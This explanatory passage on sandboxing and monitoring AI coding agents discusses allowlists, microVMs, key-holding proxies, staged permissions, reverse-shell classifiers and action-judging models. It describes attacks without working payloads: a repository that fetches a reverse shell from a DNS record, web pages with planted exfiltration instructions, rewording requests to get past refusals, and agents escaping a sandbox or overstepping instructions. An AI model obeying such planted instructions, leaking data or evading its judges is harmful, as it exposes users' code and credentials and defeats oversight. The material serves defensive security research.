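The reverse shell fails at its first operation because the kernel finds no route to the outside machine and returns an error. The program may still start a shell, but the outsider has no connection to it. If the program instead requests a tunnel through the proxy, the proxy rejects the request because the host matches no rule. The hostile code that Zhu and colleagues hid in software projects would fail the same way, whether or not the model had opened the file containing it.

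An attempt to connect directly bypasses the proxy, so it won't appear in the proxy's log. To detect it, the operator also needs a record from the firewall or packet filter. SNAS, for example, logs the packets it blocks on the machine.

For the package download, the proxy looks up the registry's name, checks the address, confirms the server name, reads the request and finds a GET for a permitted path. It then forwards and logs the request. These checks don't show that the package is safe. Hostile code in the package is subject to the same three rules when it tries to connect, but it can still damage the project or add code that will run later on a machine with an open network.

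The risk of uploads to package registries justifies decrypting the agent's traffic. Many registries let anyone with an account publish a package, so hostile code could carry an attacker's login and use it to publish the user's files where the attacker can download them. Address and domain rules can't distinguish this upload from the agent's normal downloads if both use the same host. The request rule blocks it because publishing requires a method that the rule doesn't allow.

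The name lookup fails because of how the operator set up DNS, not because of the three rules. Many designs give the sandbox a DNS service. The Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* permits traffic to the cluster's DNS service, and NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted servers. In the policy above, the agent doesn't need a DNS service because the proxy looks up the registry's name for it.

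### The assumption behind the list

The case for a closed network assumes that permitted destinations cannot pass data on. Ghosh notes that a service that fetches material for a caller, such as Go's package service, can relay private data. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's also allows access to whatever its users publish there, which gives an agent a possible channel for exfiltration. In *Caging the Agents*, the allowlist for operations agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram, where an attacker can open an account as easily as the company can.

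## The case for isolating the machine and withholding secrets

An allowlist can't guarantee that data stays inside if an attacker can open an account on a permitted service. The fourth approach therefore runs the agent on a disposable machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

Training, prompts and classifiers make misbehaviour less likely, but an attacker can search for the cases where they fail. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore requires every control to hold even when an attacker has taken over the agent and chooses each of its tool calls. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) makes the same assumption when designing a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Prasakis assumes the attacker has full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why the agent turned hostile.

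Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and its host computer protects the host. The boundary between the sandbox and the network protects the data inside the sandbox and shields other machines from attack. Isolation strengthens only the first. If an operator puts a customer database in a microVM and leaves the network open, hostile code will probably not damage the host, but it can send the whole database to a stranger, so the approach also requires the operator to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

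### Restricting a process

The lightest sandboxes run the code as an ordinary process and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, while Landlock limits which files a process can read or write and which TCP ports it can use. Seatbelt enforces similar policies on macOS.

The process still makes its permitted calls directly to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker needs a gap in the rules or a flaw in a part of the kernel that those calls can reach.

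*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines seccomp and Landlock in a sandbox that runs on developers' own Linux machines without administrator rights or a container image. Wang and Zheng assume that the code may be hostile or may read data an attacker wrote. They trust the kernel, Sandlock's supervising program and the agent's harness. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), attackers who already have administrator rights, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend a microVM instead for machines shared by mutually hostile customers.

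Sandlock enforces some rules in the kernel and others through its supervisor, depending on when the necessary information is available. The operator can list the permitted folders before the program starts, so the kernel enforces that rule by itself. The address a program tries to contact is known only when it makes the call. Sandlock therefore holds the call, as AgentBouncer does, and its supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If the supervisor approved the original call instead, another part of the program could change the address between the check and the connection. The operator can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by removing network access when installation ends and the tests begin.

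Sandlock allowed or refused each operation as its policy required in ten checks, which covered files, network destinations, separation between stages and resource limits. None of the checks attempted to break out of it. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to each command, and a Redis database ran at practically full speed inside it. When the supervisor handles a connection, a short exchange of messages takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each response from its model. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12.

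### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Namespaces restrict a container's view of the machine by separating its files, processes and network, while control groups limit its memory and processor time. Code in the container normally can't see the host's other processes or files, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so one exploitable kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but finds Seatbelt harder to rank, because Seatbelt also shares the host's kernel and its strength depends on the policy and the threat.

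gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and exposes much less of the host's kernel to them. An attacker would have to compromise gVisor and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can reach.

A microVM runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so hostile code can take over that kernel without affecting the host's. To escape, the code would have to break either the virtual machine monitor (the host program that simulates the hardware) or the virtualisation support in the host's kernel. Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, simulates only a few devices, which leaves an attacker less code to probe. Ghosh chose it for agent jobs for this reason and because it starts quickly. Even so, no boundary is certain to hold. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging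 Face in July 2026 first escaped a sandbox by exploiting a chain of flaws.

### Start-up time

Three recent papers timed these mechanisms. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) started a small web server from nothing and measured the time until its first reply. Wang and Zheng timed a command that prints a line of text. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc, which creates and launches containers, inside a virtual machine with a single processor.

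| Mechanism | What the researchers timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | First reply from a web server | 3 ms | Segarra and colleagues |
| Sandlock | One short command | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (runc) | Creating and launching the container | 44 ms | *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* |
| Container (Docker) | One short command | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng |
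| gVisor | First reply from a web server | 161 ms | Segarra and colleagues |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | First reply from a web server | 69 ms | Segarra and colleagues |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | First reply from a web server | 1,055 ms | Segarra and colleagues |

Only times from the same paper are directly comparable. In Segarra and colleagues' tests, gVisor started more than six times as fast as a freshly booted Firecracker machine. But Firecracker started faster than gVisor when it used a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that had already booted. Firecracker was also faster once running. A small web request took 240 microseconds in Firecracker, 387 in gVisor and 121 without a sandbox.

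*Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and makes reading a file from start to finish 20 to 40% slower. The healthcare agents in that paper spend most of their time waiting for a model, so the slower reads hardly affect them. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads many more files, so it would probably be noticeably slower.

How often the sandbox starts can matter more than which mechanism it uses. According to Wang and Zheng, an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At the speeds in the table, starting a new Docker container for each of 200 commands would take about 53 seconds. Sandlock would add about one second across the same commands, and booting one Firecracker machine for the whole task would also take about a second. Start-up time is therefore a good reason to avoid giving every command its own container, but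 not to reject a microVM that lasts for the whole task.

Software packages can cause much longer delays than the boundary. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container with three large Python packages that the machine had not stored locally. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 to download and unpack the layer with the packages and 2.1 to start the container and load them. When they instead restored snapshots that each had one of the packages already in memory, the sandbox was ready in under half a second. For each request, their system chooses one of several such snapshots, makes a fresh container from it, and destroys the container afterwards.

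### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Isolation doesn't protect an access key that the operator puts inside the sandbox. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. A proxy outside the sandbox can let the agent use the key without holding it, by adding the key to the agent's requests, as SplitBench's relay does for the model service.

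In Ghosh's system, the operator gives the key to the host and specifies the exact sites that may receive it and the request header that carries it. The sandbox receives only a placeholder, which the agent's software uses as if it were the key. When a request leaves the sandbox, the proxy decrypts it, checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key. The proxy blocks the request if the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic it can read. If the site repeats the key in its response, the proxy removes it. Before the job starts, the system searches the workspace for the key and refuses any file that contains it.

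*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a similar design, which keeps keys in a vault. Code in the sandbox asked GitHub which user it was logged in as, and GitHub answered correctly although the code had supplied no credential. The researchers then searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common credential locations and found no secrets. These results show that the sandbox can use a key without storing it in the usual places, but not how well the vault would resist an attack.

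Hostile code in the sandbox can still send its own requests through the proxy, which will add the key to those too. If the key allows publishing to a public repository, the code can publish private files there without reading the key. The operator therefore also has to limit what the key permits.

One way is to replace the key with permission for particular actions. In Jin and colleagues' prototype, the agent asks a local broker program to make a specific kind of web request or run a command over SSH. The broker holds the credential and checks each request against a policy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes another limit for agents acting on a user's behalf: a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that a service allows only actions permitted to both. This prevents an agent with broad permissions from exceeding the authority of the person who asked for the work.

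*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tokens that expire automatically, so a thief has less time to use them. But a program that acts immediately can still copy 4.5 gigabytes over a 10-megabit connection before a one-hour token expires, which is nearly half of the 10-gigabyte database in the earlier example. Restricting the token to one harmless table protects the rest of the database from the start.

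### What goes in and what comes out

NVIDIA recommends preventing the sandbox from reading anything outside the workspace, which protects the credentials in a developer's home folder. It treats blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory, because some files there, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically, and hostile code that edits one can later run outside the sandbox.

Secrets inside the workspace are harder to withhold. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the trade-off for a project's own secret files, such as one that stores a database password. Hiding them in the sandbox stops some legitimate work, because the program may not run without them, but leaving them visible lets an agent that follows a planted instruction read them. The same source suggests removing environment variables with secret-like names from every command and requiring explicit approval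 when a tool needs one.

Ghosh gives the sandbox a copy of the project and leaves out files whose names or types suggest credentials. SideKernel instead shares the developer's current folder directly with the microVM, so changes appear on the host at once. Prasakis accepts, in return for this convenience, the risk that the agent may read, alter or destroy anything in that folder. The microVM's separate kernel can't protect those files, because the developer has deliberately shared them. SideKernel also automatically makes network ports opened in the sandbox available on the host, which a hostile program could use to offer a malicious service there.

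Ghosh's system returns the agent's changes as a patch, a list of edits that the host can check for harm before applying any of them. A separate program approves or refuses each file, and changes to files that control automated builds need the operator's explicit permission. Sandlock can similarly hold back a command's file changes so the harness can preview them before keeping or discarding them.

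Destroying the sandbox after a task removes any hostile program left running and any private data left behind. Ghosh's microVMs hold everything written outside the workspace in memory, so it is lost when the machine is destroyed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls for a new sandbox for every session, because a shared sandbox can pass contamination from one user to the next.

Saved images can undermine the isolation between sandboxes. SideKernel starts a temporary microVM each time, but lets the user save installed packages and settings for later sandboxes. If a hostile package is present when the user saves, later sandboxes will contain it too. Segarra and colleagues require that a snapshot shared between customers include neither a customer's code nor any system state that the code may have influenced.

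The following table shows what each measure protects when an agent is working on a private project and needs a key for one outside service.

| Arrangement | Rest of the developer's computer | Project files | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, open network | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| MicroVM containing the project and key, open network | Protected unless the code escapes | Exposed | Exposed |
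| MicroVM containing the project, key held by a proxy, open network | Protected unless the code escapes | Exposed | Hostile code can use it but not copy it |
| As above, but with network access only to the key's service | Protected unless the code escapes | Exposed only through that service | Hostile code can use it but not copy it |

A stronger boundary around the microVM would improve only the first of the three protections. The agent needs the project files to do its work, and those files stay exposed as long as any network path remains.

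### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in something it reads and receive the private data in return. Removing private data leaves nothing to steal, removing untrusted content leaves the attacker no easy way to direct the agent, and removing outside communication leaves the data no route out. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should combine at most two of the three in one session. Meta's version of the third element also includes the ability to change things, because an attacker may want to cause damage instead of stealing data.

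A single sandbox rarely removes any of the three, because it needs every permission that any step of the task requires and normally keeps them all until the task ends. An agent that downloads packages for two minutes and then tests private code for an hour has access to both the network and the code the whole time.

Splitting an agent's task into stages allows each stage to have different permissions. For example, installing a private project's dependencies, running its tests and publishing the number that passed could be three separate stages.

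| Stage | Private code | Untrusted content | Outside communication | What hostile code could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages | No | Yes, the packages | Yes | Send out data, but only from a machine with no private files |
| Run the tests | Yes | Yes, the packages | No | Read the code, but not send it |
| Publish the count | No | Only the count | Yes | Publish a false number |

A hostile package can run in each of the first two stages, but it never has the private code and a connection at the same time. It could open a reverse shell during installation, but the attacker would find only public packages. The operator has to destroy the first sandbox and pass on only the installed files so that the connection doesn't survive into the second stage.

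Sandlock builds such arrangements by connecting separately confined processes with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, one process reads a private file and passes its contents to a second process, which converts the text to capital letters. The second process can't open the file itself, so an attacker who took control of it would get only what came through the pipe.

Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock controls what each stage can reach but doesn't check the data passed between stages, so a compromised stage can still send misleading or harmful data to the next. They add that the protection depends on the designer dividing the stages well, because Sandlock enforces whatever separation it is given. In the example above, the last stage accepts only a number, which can carry little private code. If it accepted the full test output, hostile code could print the project's source there and the last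 stage would publish it.

The division also has to apply to the model. If one agent directs all three stages and reads their full output, its prompt can contain both private code and a planted instruction while it has a tool that reaches the network. Even if its commands run in separate sandboxes, the agent could carry data between them.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design that uses two agents to limit the effect of planted instructions. The reader examines untrusted material such as log files, and has only read-only tools and no outside connection. It sends a structured summary to the planner, which chooses the actions and never sees the original text. A planted instruction may corrupt a value in the summary, but it should not be able to determine which tools the planner uses. The paper notes that a compromised reader can still write a misleading summary, and it reports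 no measurements of how well the design works.

### Tasks that resist splitting

Staging works best when each step's needs are clear before the task starts, but agents often discover them along the way. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent loaded new packages after its first turn. Unless the sandbox already contained those packages, a strictly staged system would have to return to an installation stage. The request for a new package would then come from an agent that had seen the private code, so the installation stage should accept only package names and check them before using the network.

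Some tasks need all three elements in almost every step. When an agent debugs private code against a live outside service, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, it has to read the code to compose a request, send the request out, and read a reply that an attacker may have written. Its next request depends on both the code and the reply. Answering customers' questions from private records has the same difficulty, because an outsider writes the question and receives the answer.

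For such cases, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* requires a person's approval before an agent can combine the three elements. The reviewer would have to inspect each outgoing message for private data, which is slow and becomes less reliable as the number of messages grows. For debugging, a developer can often replace the private data with invented customer records and a test account that has no access to the real service. The agent can then read the untrusted replies and communicate freely, although the source code remains exposed. An agent that answers real customers can't work from invented records, so the operator can at best limit it to the record of the customer who is asking.

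## Can harmful code be told from ordinary code in advance?

When an operator can't divide a task into safe stages, the main option left before anything runs is to judge each command. This works only if the checker catches nearly all attacks and allows nearly all ordinary commands. A trained classifier can do both very well for known types of reverse shell. The evidence that it can do so is much weaker for new kinds of attack, exfiltration, and programs that fetch part of their code while running.

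### A near-perfect score on known attacks

In 2024, Trizna and colleagues tested how well different detectors find reverse shells among a large company's ordinary commands. They recorded two hours of activity on a network of about 50,000 Linux machines for training, and another two hours a month later for testing, in case ordinary activity had changed. The recordings provided about 266,000 distinct harmless commands for training and 235,000 for testing. Their system, QuasarNix, filled in attack templates to generate a similar number of reverse-shell commands for each set.

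The researchers compared the detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Detector | Reverse shells caught |
|---|---|
| Published signatures | 3.37% |
| Tree-based classifier, trained on one standard version of each attack | 7.12% |
| The same classifier, trained on the generated variants | 99.94% |

The classifier combines 100 small decision trees, each of which tests which tokens a command contains, and it trained in 14 seconds. The improvement came from the variety of the examples, since the type of model stayed the same. When the researchers just repeated the standard versions until there were as many of them as harmless commands, the classifier still caught only 7.75%.

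A detector can score well overall and still fail completely when false positives must be very rare. One neural network in the study gave a harmful command a higher score than a harmless one 99.99% of the time, but it caught nothing at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, presumably because a few harmless commands received the highest scores of all.

The tree-based classifier's result also needs some caution, because the same program generated the attacks for training and testing. Trizna and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the templates to training and 30% to testing, so the classifier hadn't seen the templates used for the test attacks. But some templates are nearly identical, such as those that carry out the same attack in two versions of Python, and the program filled all of them with the same kinds of values. The 99.94% is therefore good evidence that a classifier can recognise new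 variants of familiar attacks, but weak evidence that it can recognise an attack that resembles none of the templates.

The false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks, because one in 100,000 of the harmless test commands is only about two commands. The threshold therefore depended on a couple of unusual cases, and another two hours of recording might have contained several more.

When the researchers rewrote the harmful commands without changing their effect, some models' accuracy fell to 0%. Adversarial training, which adds rewritten commands to the training data, largely restored detection, but the researchers acknowledge that kinds of rewriting they did not consider might still evade it.

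### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The network in the study generates about 12 million events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives 120 false alarms a day. If the detector also catches the day's one real attack, 1 of its 121 alerts is real, or 0.8%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real, with one attack a day |
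|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 120 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 12 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 12 million | 1 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99.94% to 100% would barely change these shares. The system at Google that Momeni and colleagues describe receives up to 250 billion events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean up to 2.5 million false alarms a day.

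The figure of 120 is approximate because Trizna and colleagues measured the rate on distinct commands, and the same command can run many times. A harmless command that triggers the detector and runs every minute on 1,000 machines would raise 1.44 million alerts a day. A system that merges duplicates would reduce these to one, and might well produce fewer than 120 alerts in total.

### How an agent changes the sum

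An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, a pace in line with Wang and Zheng's figure, runs 14,400 in eight hours. If 1 in 100,000 commands set off a false alarm, that agent would produce about one a week. A company with 1,000 such agents would get 144 a day, slightly more than the whole network in the study.

However, the rate would probably be worse for a coding agent. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* reported in 2021 that text rules usually raise many false positives because administrators and developers use the same tools as intruders. A coding agent does a developer's work all day. The harmless commands in the QuasarNix study came from machines used only for internal maintenance, where the work is presumably more repetitive than an agent's.

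Trizna and colleagues also found that their classifier's strongest sign of harm was the punctuation in IP addresses, which an agent testing a web service may use constantly. After adversarial training, the classifier relied less on particular signs of harm and more on tokens typical of the company's ordinary commands. An agent that moves to a new project may suddenly stop using those tokens, which could make its harmless commands harder to recognise. If the classifier's false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the agent above would trigger 14 false alarms a day.

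Agents may also encounter attacks more often than an average machine. Suppose a company's agents try out 100 unfamiliar repositories in a day, running 200 commands for each, and one repository opens a reverse shell. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector would raise an average of 0.2 false alarms over the 20,000 commands, so about five in six alerts would be real. An alert from the same detector is therefore much more likely to be real in sessions that involve untrusted code than across a whole network.

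False positives also have different consequences in the two settings. An alert takes an analyst's time, but a refusal in the harness usually goes back to the agent. Anthropic estimates that a false positive in Claude Code leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Its judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of tool calls, which is on average less than one call in a session of 200. At that rate, 12 million events a day would give analysts 48,000 false alarms. A detector can therefore be practical for checking an agent's actions even if it raises too many false alarms to be useful to a security team.

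### The limit in theory

No checker can eliminate these errors for programs in general. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to properties of what a program does, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

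No checker can always tell whether a program will open a reverse shell. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no checker can always do. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first with its network access removed and then opens a reverse shell. The second program opens the shell exactly when the first one stops, so a correct answer about the second would also tell us whether the first stops.

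Fred Cohen reached a similar conclusion about computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, presented in 1984. He imagined a program that runs a supposedly perfect virus checker on itself, then spreads if the checker classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the checker classifies it as a virus. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

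These results rule out a checker that handles every possible program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Dropping any one of these requirements makes a checker possible. A checker can refuse whatever it can't prove harmless, so that it misses no attacks but blocks some legitimate programs. A harness can also accept only commands whose effects it can fully determine. Or the checker can make mistakes at a known rate, as QuasarNix does.

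Neither proof limits how accurate a checker can be on the programs that developers and agents write. Most of those are probably far easier to analyse than the contradictory programs in the proofs. But this is less reassuring when an attacker can look for a program that the checker gets wrong.

The proofs also concern prediction. A process monitor that pauses each system call can wait until a program tries to connect to an outside machine, instead of predicting whether it ever will, but the monitor still has to decide whether to allow the connection.

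### When the harmful part is missing

Rice and Cohen assumed that a checker has the complete program, but a real checker may have only part of it. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a demonstration in which a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. They carried it out for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, and published it on 25 June.

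Claude Code installed the project's dependencies and tried to use the program, which stopped with an ordinary error message giving the command to initialise it. The agent ran that command, which started a set-up script that looked up a DNS text record and executed whatever it contained. The attacker controlled the record and had put a disguised command in it that opened a reverse shell under the developer's account. The developer's terminal displayed only two routine lines about preparing the environment.

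The command that opened the shell was not in any of the project's files. The attacker could also replace it at any time by editing the record, which would leave no trace in the repository's history. A scan or trial run that finds nothing therefore does not show that a later run will be safe.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) concludes that scanners and reviewers had little to flag in the attack. Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in concluding that no scanner would ever catch it, because the script did contain the instruction to fetch a value and execute it. A data-flow analyser could report that path from the network to a shell, but not what the fetched command would do. Many legitimate installers also download code and run it, so a rule against every such path would block them too.

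Claude Code's judge has a similar problem, because it normally receives the agent's command but not the project script that the command starts. In this case, the command came from the project's setup instructions.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a set-up command will actually run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. The harness would have to execute the same copy of the fetched content that it checked, because a second lookup could return something different. It would also have to follow every download a script makes, and an ordinary installation may download hundreds of files.

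They report only one demonstration and no success rate, so the demonstration is evidence that the attack is possible but not of how often it works. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with hostile repositories are better evidence of how often such attacks work, but the hostile code in those experiments was in the project's files, where a checker could in principle have found it.

### How well models judge what they can read

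Even without a separate checker, a model may refuse to run harmful code. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 agents built on the models of that time. Each agent was asked to carry out risky operations in a container, such as deleting a sensitive file. A script then checked whether the agent had refused, tried and failed, or succeeded. The 4,050 test cases covered 25 kinds of risk. Some contained Python code or commands for Bash, a common Linux shell, and others described the operation in plain language.

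The agents refused Python code more often than Bash commands, and code more often than plain-language requests for the same kind of operation, so they were evidently reacting partly to the form of the request. They also refused dangerous operations on the operating system more often than they refused to run code with security flaws. The models are now obsolete, but newer agents are also sensitive to form. In 2026, Fu and colleagues reworded requests that Codex and Claude Code had previously resisted, and got them to perform the actions.

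Most of the recent tests have examined a second model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic tested Claude Code's judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts. In August 2026, Anthropic added a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

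Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested the same product in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the results, the 128 scenarios varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. The scenarios produced 253 actions, which another Claude model labelled as safe or unsafe and humans verified.

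Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested judges on 549 individual shell commands, 220 of them dangerous. One judge was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that received each command without the user's request. Another was their own system, CARE, which applies fixed rules first and sends only doubtful commands to that model.

| Judge and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
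|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: synthetic exfiltration and real tool calls | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: real oversteps and real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: Apollo's attacks, before strengthening | 12% | Not reported |
| Claude Code: Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not reported |
| Claude Code: stress test on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: single shell commands | 32.7% | 11.25% |
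| CARE: single shell commands | 24.1% | 0.91% |

The range for Claude Code alone is very wide, probably mainly because the tests measure different things. In the exfiltration set, the harm is usually visible in the action, for example when the agent sends a credential to an outside address. In the stress test, whether an action was harmful depended on how much the user had authorised. A judge may correctly identify that a command deletes files but still be wrong about which files the user meant.

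Part of the 81% also comes from actions that never reached the judge, since Claude Code skips it for most edits inside the project. But among the 160 actions it did review, the judge still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In CARE's results, fixed rules alone caught as many dangerous commands as the full system of rules plus a model. The model reviewed 23 of the 549 commands and cut false alarms from six to three. As the second stage, it could not catch anything the rules had let through.

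The rules did less well on attacks from other sources. On F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, the model alone scored 84 to CARE's 69 on misuses of common Linux programs, and 74 to 66 on published exploit code. A model seems to transfer better to unfamiliar attacks but to raise more false alarms on ordinary commands.

Those false alarms accumulate as an agent works. When the same model checked one command for each of 300 harmless tasks, it refused 44. When the agent had up to five turns per task, the refusals rose to 176, and the agent completed 57.7% of the tasks instead of 65.3%.

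Human reviewers may not do better than these judges. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5%. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that few read each one closely.

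Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from a company called Trajectory Labs. With the judge switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. This is weak evidence for the judge, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without it was only 0.09%. In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex in its reviewing mode, compared with 19.03% in the comparison mode. The comparison mode also turns off Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer isn't responsible for all of that difference.

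Willison (2026) responded that more independent confirmation was needed. He gave the example of a malicious third-party package with instructions for running a test suite. The agent's action may then look like exactly what the user requested.

### The replies that remain

Supporters of inspection can reply that an imperfect checker can still be useful, because the alternative is often a user who approves nearly everything or turns the prompts off. Inspection also works well when an agent oversteps on its own initiative, because nobody has designed its command to get past the checker. A strict checker can also refuse a script that executes something it has just downloaded, without knowing what the download contains.

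A low miss rate offers less protection against an attacker than it seems to. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row. At a miss rate of 5.7%, an agent that makes three attempts has a 16% chance of getting at least one through. If the same planted instruction reaches ten sessions, the chance that at least one leaks data is 83%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. The real risk is lower if the judge detects the same trick each time, and higher if the attacker has already found a form that the judge misses.

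The case for monitoring processes is stronger for reverse shells than for exfiltration. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the disguise lasted only until the command ran. The reverse shell then took the standard form, which existing rules detect. For exfiltration, the monitor must hold the request and judge the user's intent much as a model judge does, although the monitor knows the real destination.

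Supporters of isolation can accept that a reverse shell will sometimes open, as long as the machine holds nothing worth taking. Supporters of network restrictions can argue that, however well the repository hid its purpose, the shell would have failed to connect to an address that wasn't on the allowlist. But the harmful command reached the machine through a DNS lookup, which many restricted networks still allow.

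## Does a restricted network keep data in?

Computer scientists studied leaks through permitted communication long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's author. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

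The program could save a copy in a file that the author reads later, or send the author a message. If the operator blocks both, the program could still hide the data in the bill that the author receives for the customer's use of the service. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the author is supposed to receive it. He called the changes in speed a covert channel because they are not meant to carry information.

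A program that is allowed to communicate at all can encode a secret in its choice of permitted messages. For example, an agent that can only download packages can still leak data through which packages it requests and when.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. If it has to call others, the operator must trust or confine each one. Package services and name servers are such programs, and two of the best-documented failures of 2026 came from leaving them unconfined.

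### How fast a secret can leak

The capacity of a covert channel is the highest average rate at which it can carry information with errors as rare as the receiver needs. A noiseless channel with N distinguishable signals, each taking T seconds, has a capacity of log₂(N) / T bits per second.

Suppose a proxy lets an agent download any of 1,024 packages, at a rate of one per second. Each choice can carry 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024, so the agent can send 10 bits per second. An outsider who can see the choices, for example by publishing the packages and watching the downloads, could receive a key of 256 random bits in 26 seconds, but a 10-gigabyte database would take about 250 years.

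Noise reduces capacity but rarely removes it. If the signals are simple yes-or-no choices and the outsider misreads 11% of them at random, each signal still carries half a bit on average, and the sender can use repetition to correct the errors. Slowing the agent to one download a minute would increase the time needed to send the key from 26 seconds to 26 minutes, still shorter than many agent tasks. To protect the key, the operator has to prevent outsiders from seeing the choices.

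### Rules in the prompt and rules on the network

In practice, attackers seldom need such subtle channels, because many agents can send web requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planted instruction could trigger such a request, using Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software around the model fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the prompt, which also contained secret test data. The page included an instruction to send the secret data to the attacker's server.

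The researchers varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the link was direct or went through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives about 89%). No request reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak, so checking the answer would not have detected it.

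Sending the secret in pieces makes each request look less suspicious, but it was harder for the model. Requests arrived in 185 of 240 such runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the agent sent the secret whole. Lan and colleagues do not report how often all four pieces arrived. Their figures for partial leaks also show a lower chance of finding sensitive data in the first three requests than in the first alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

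They then tested defences on one of the combinations, with 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule in the prompt against obeying web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
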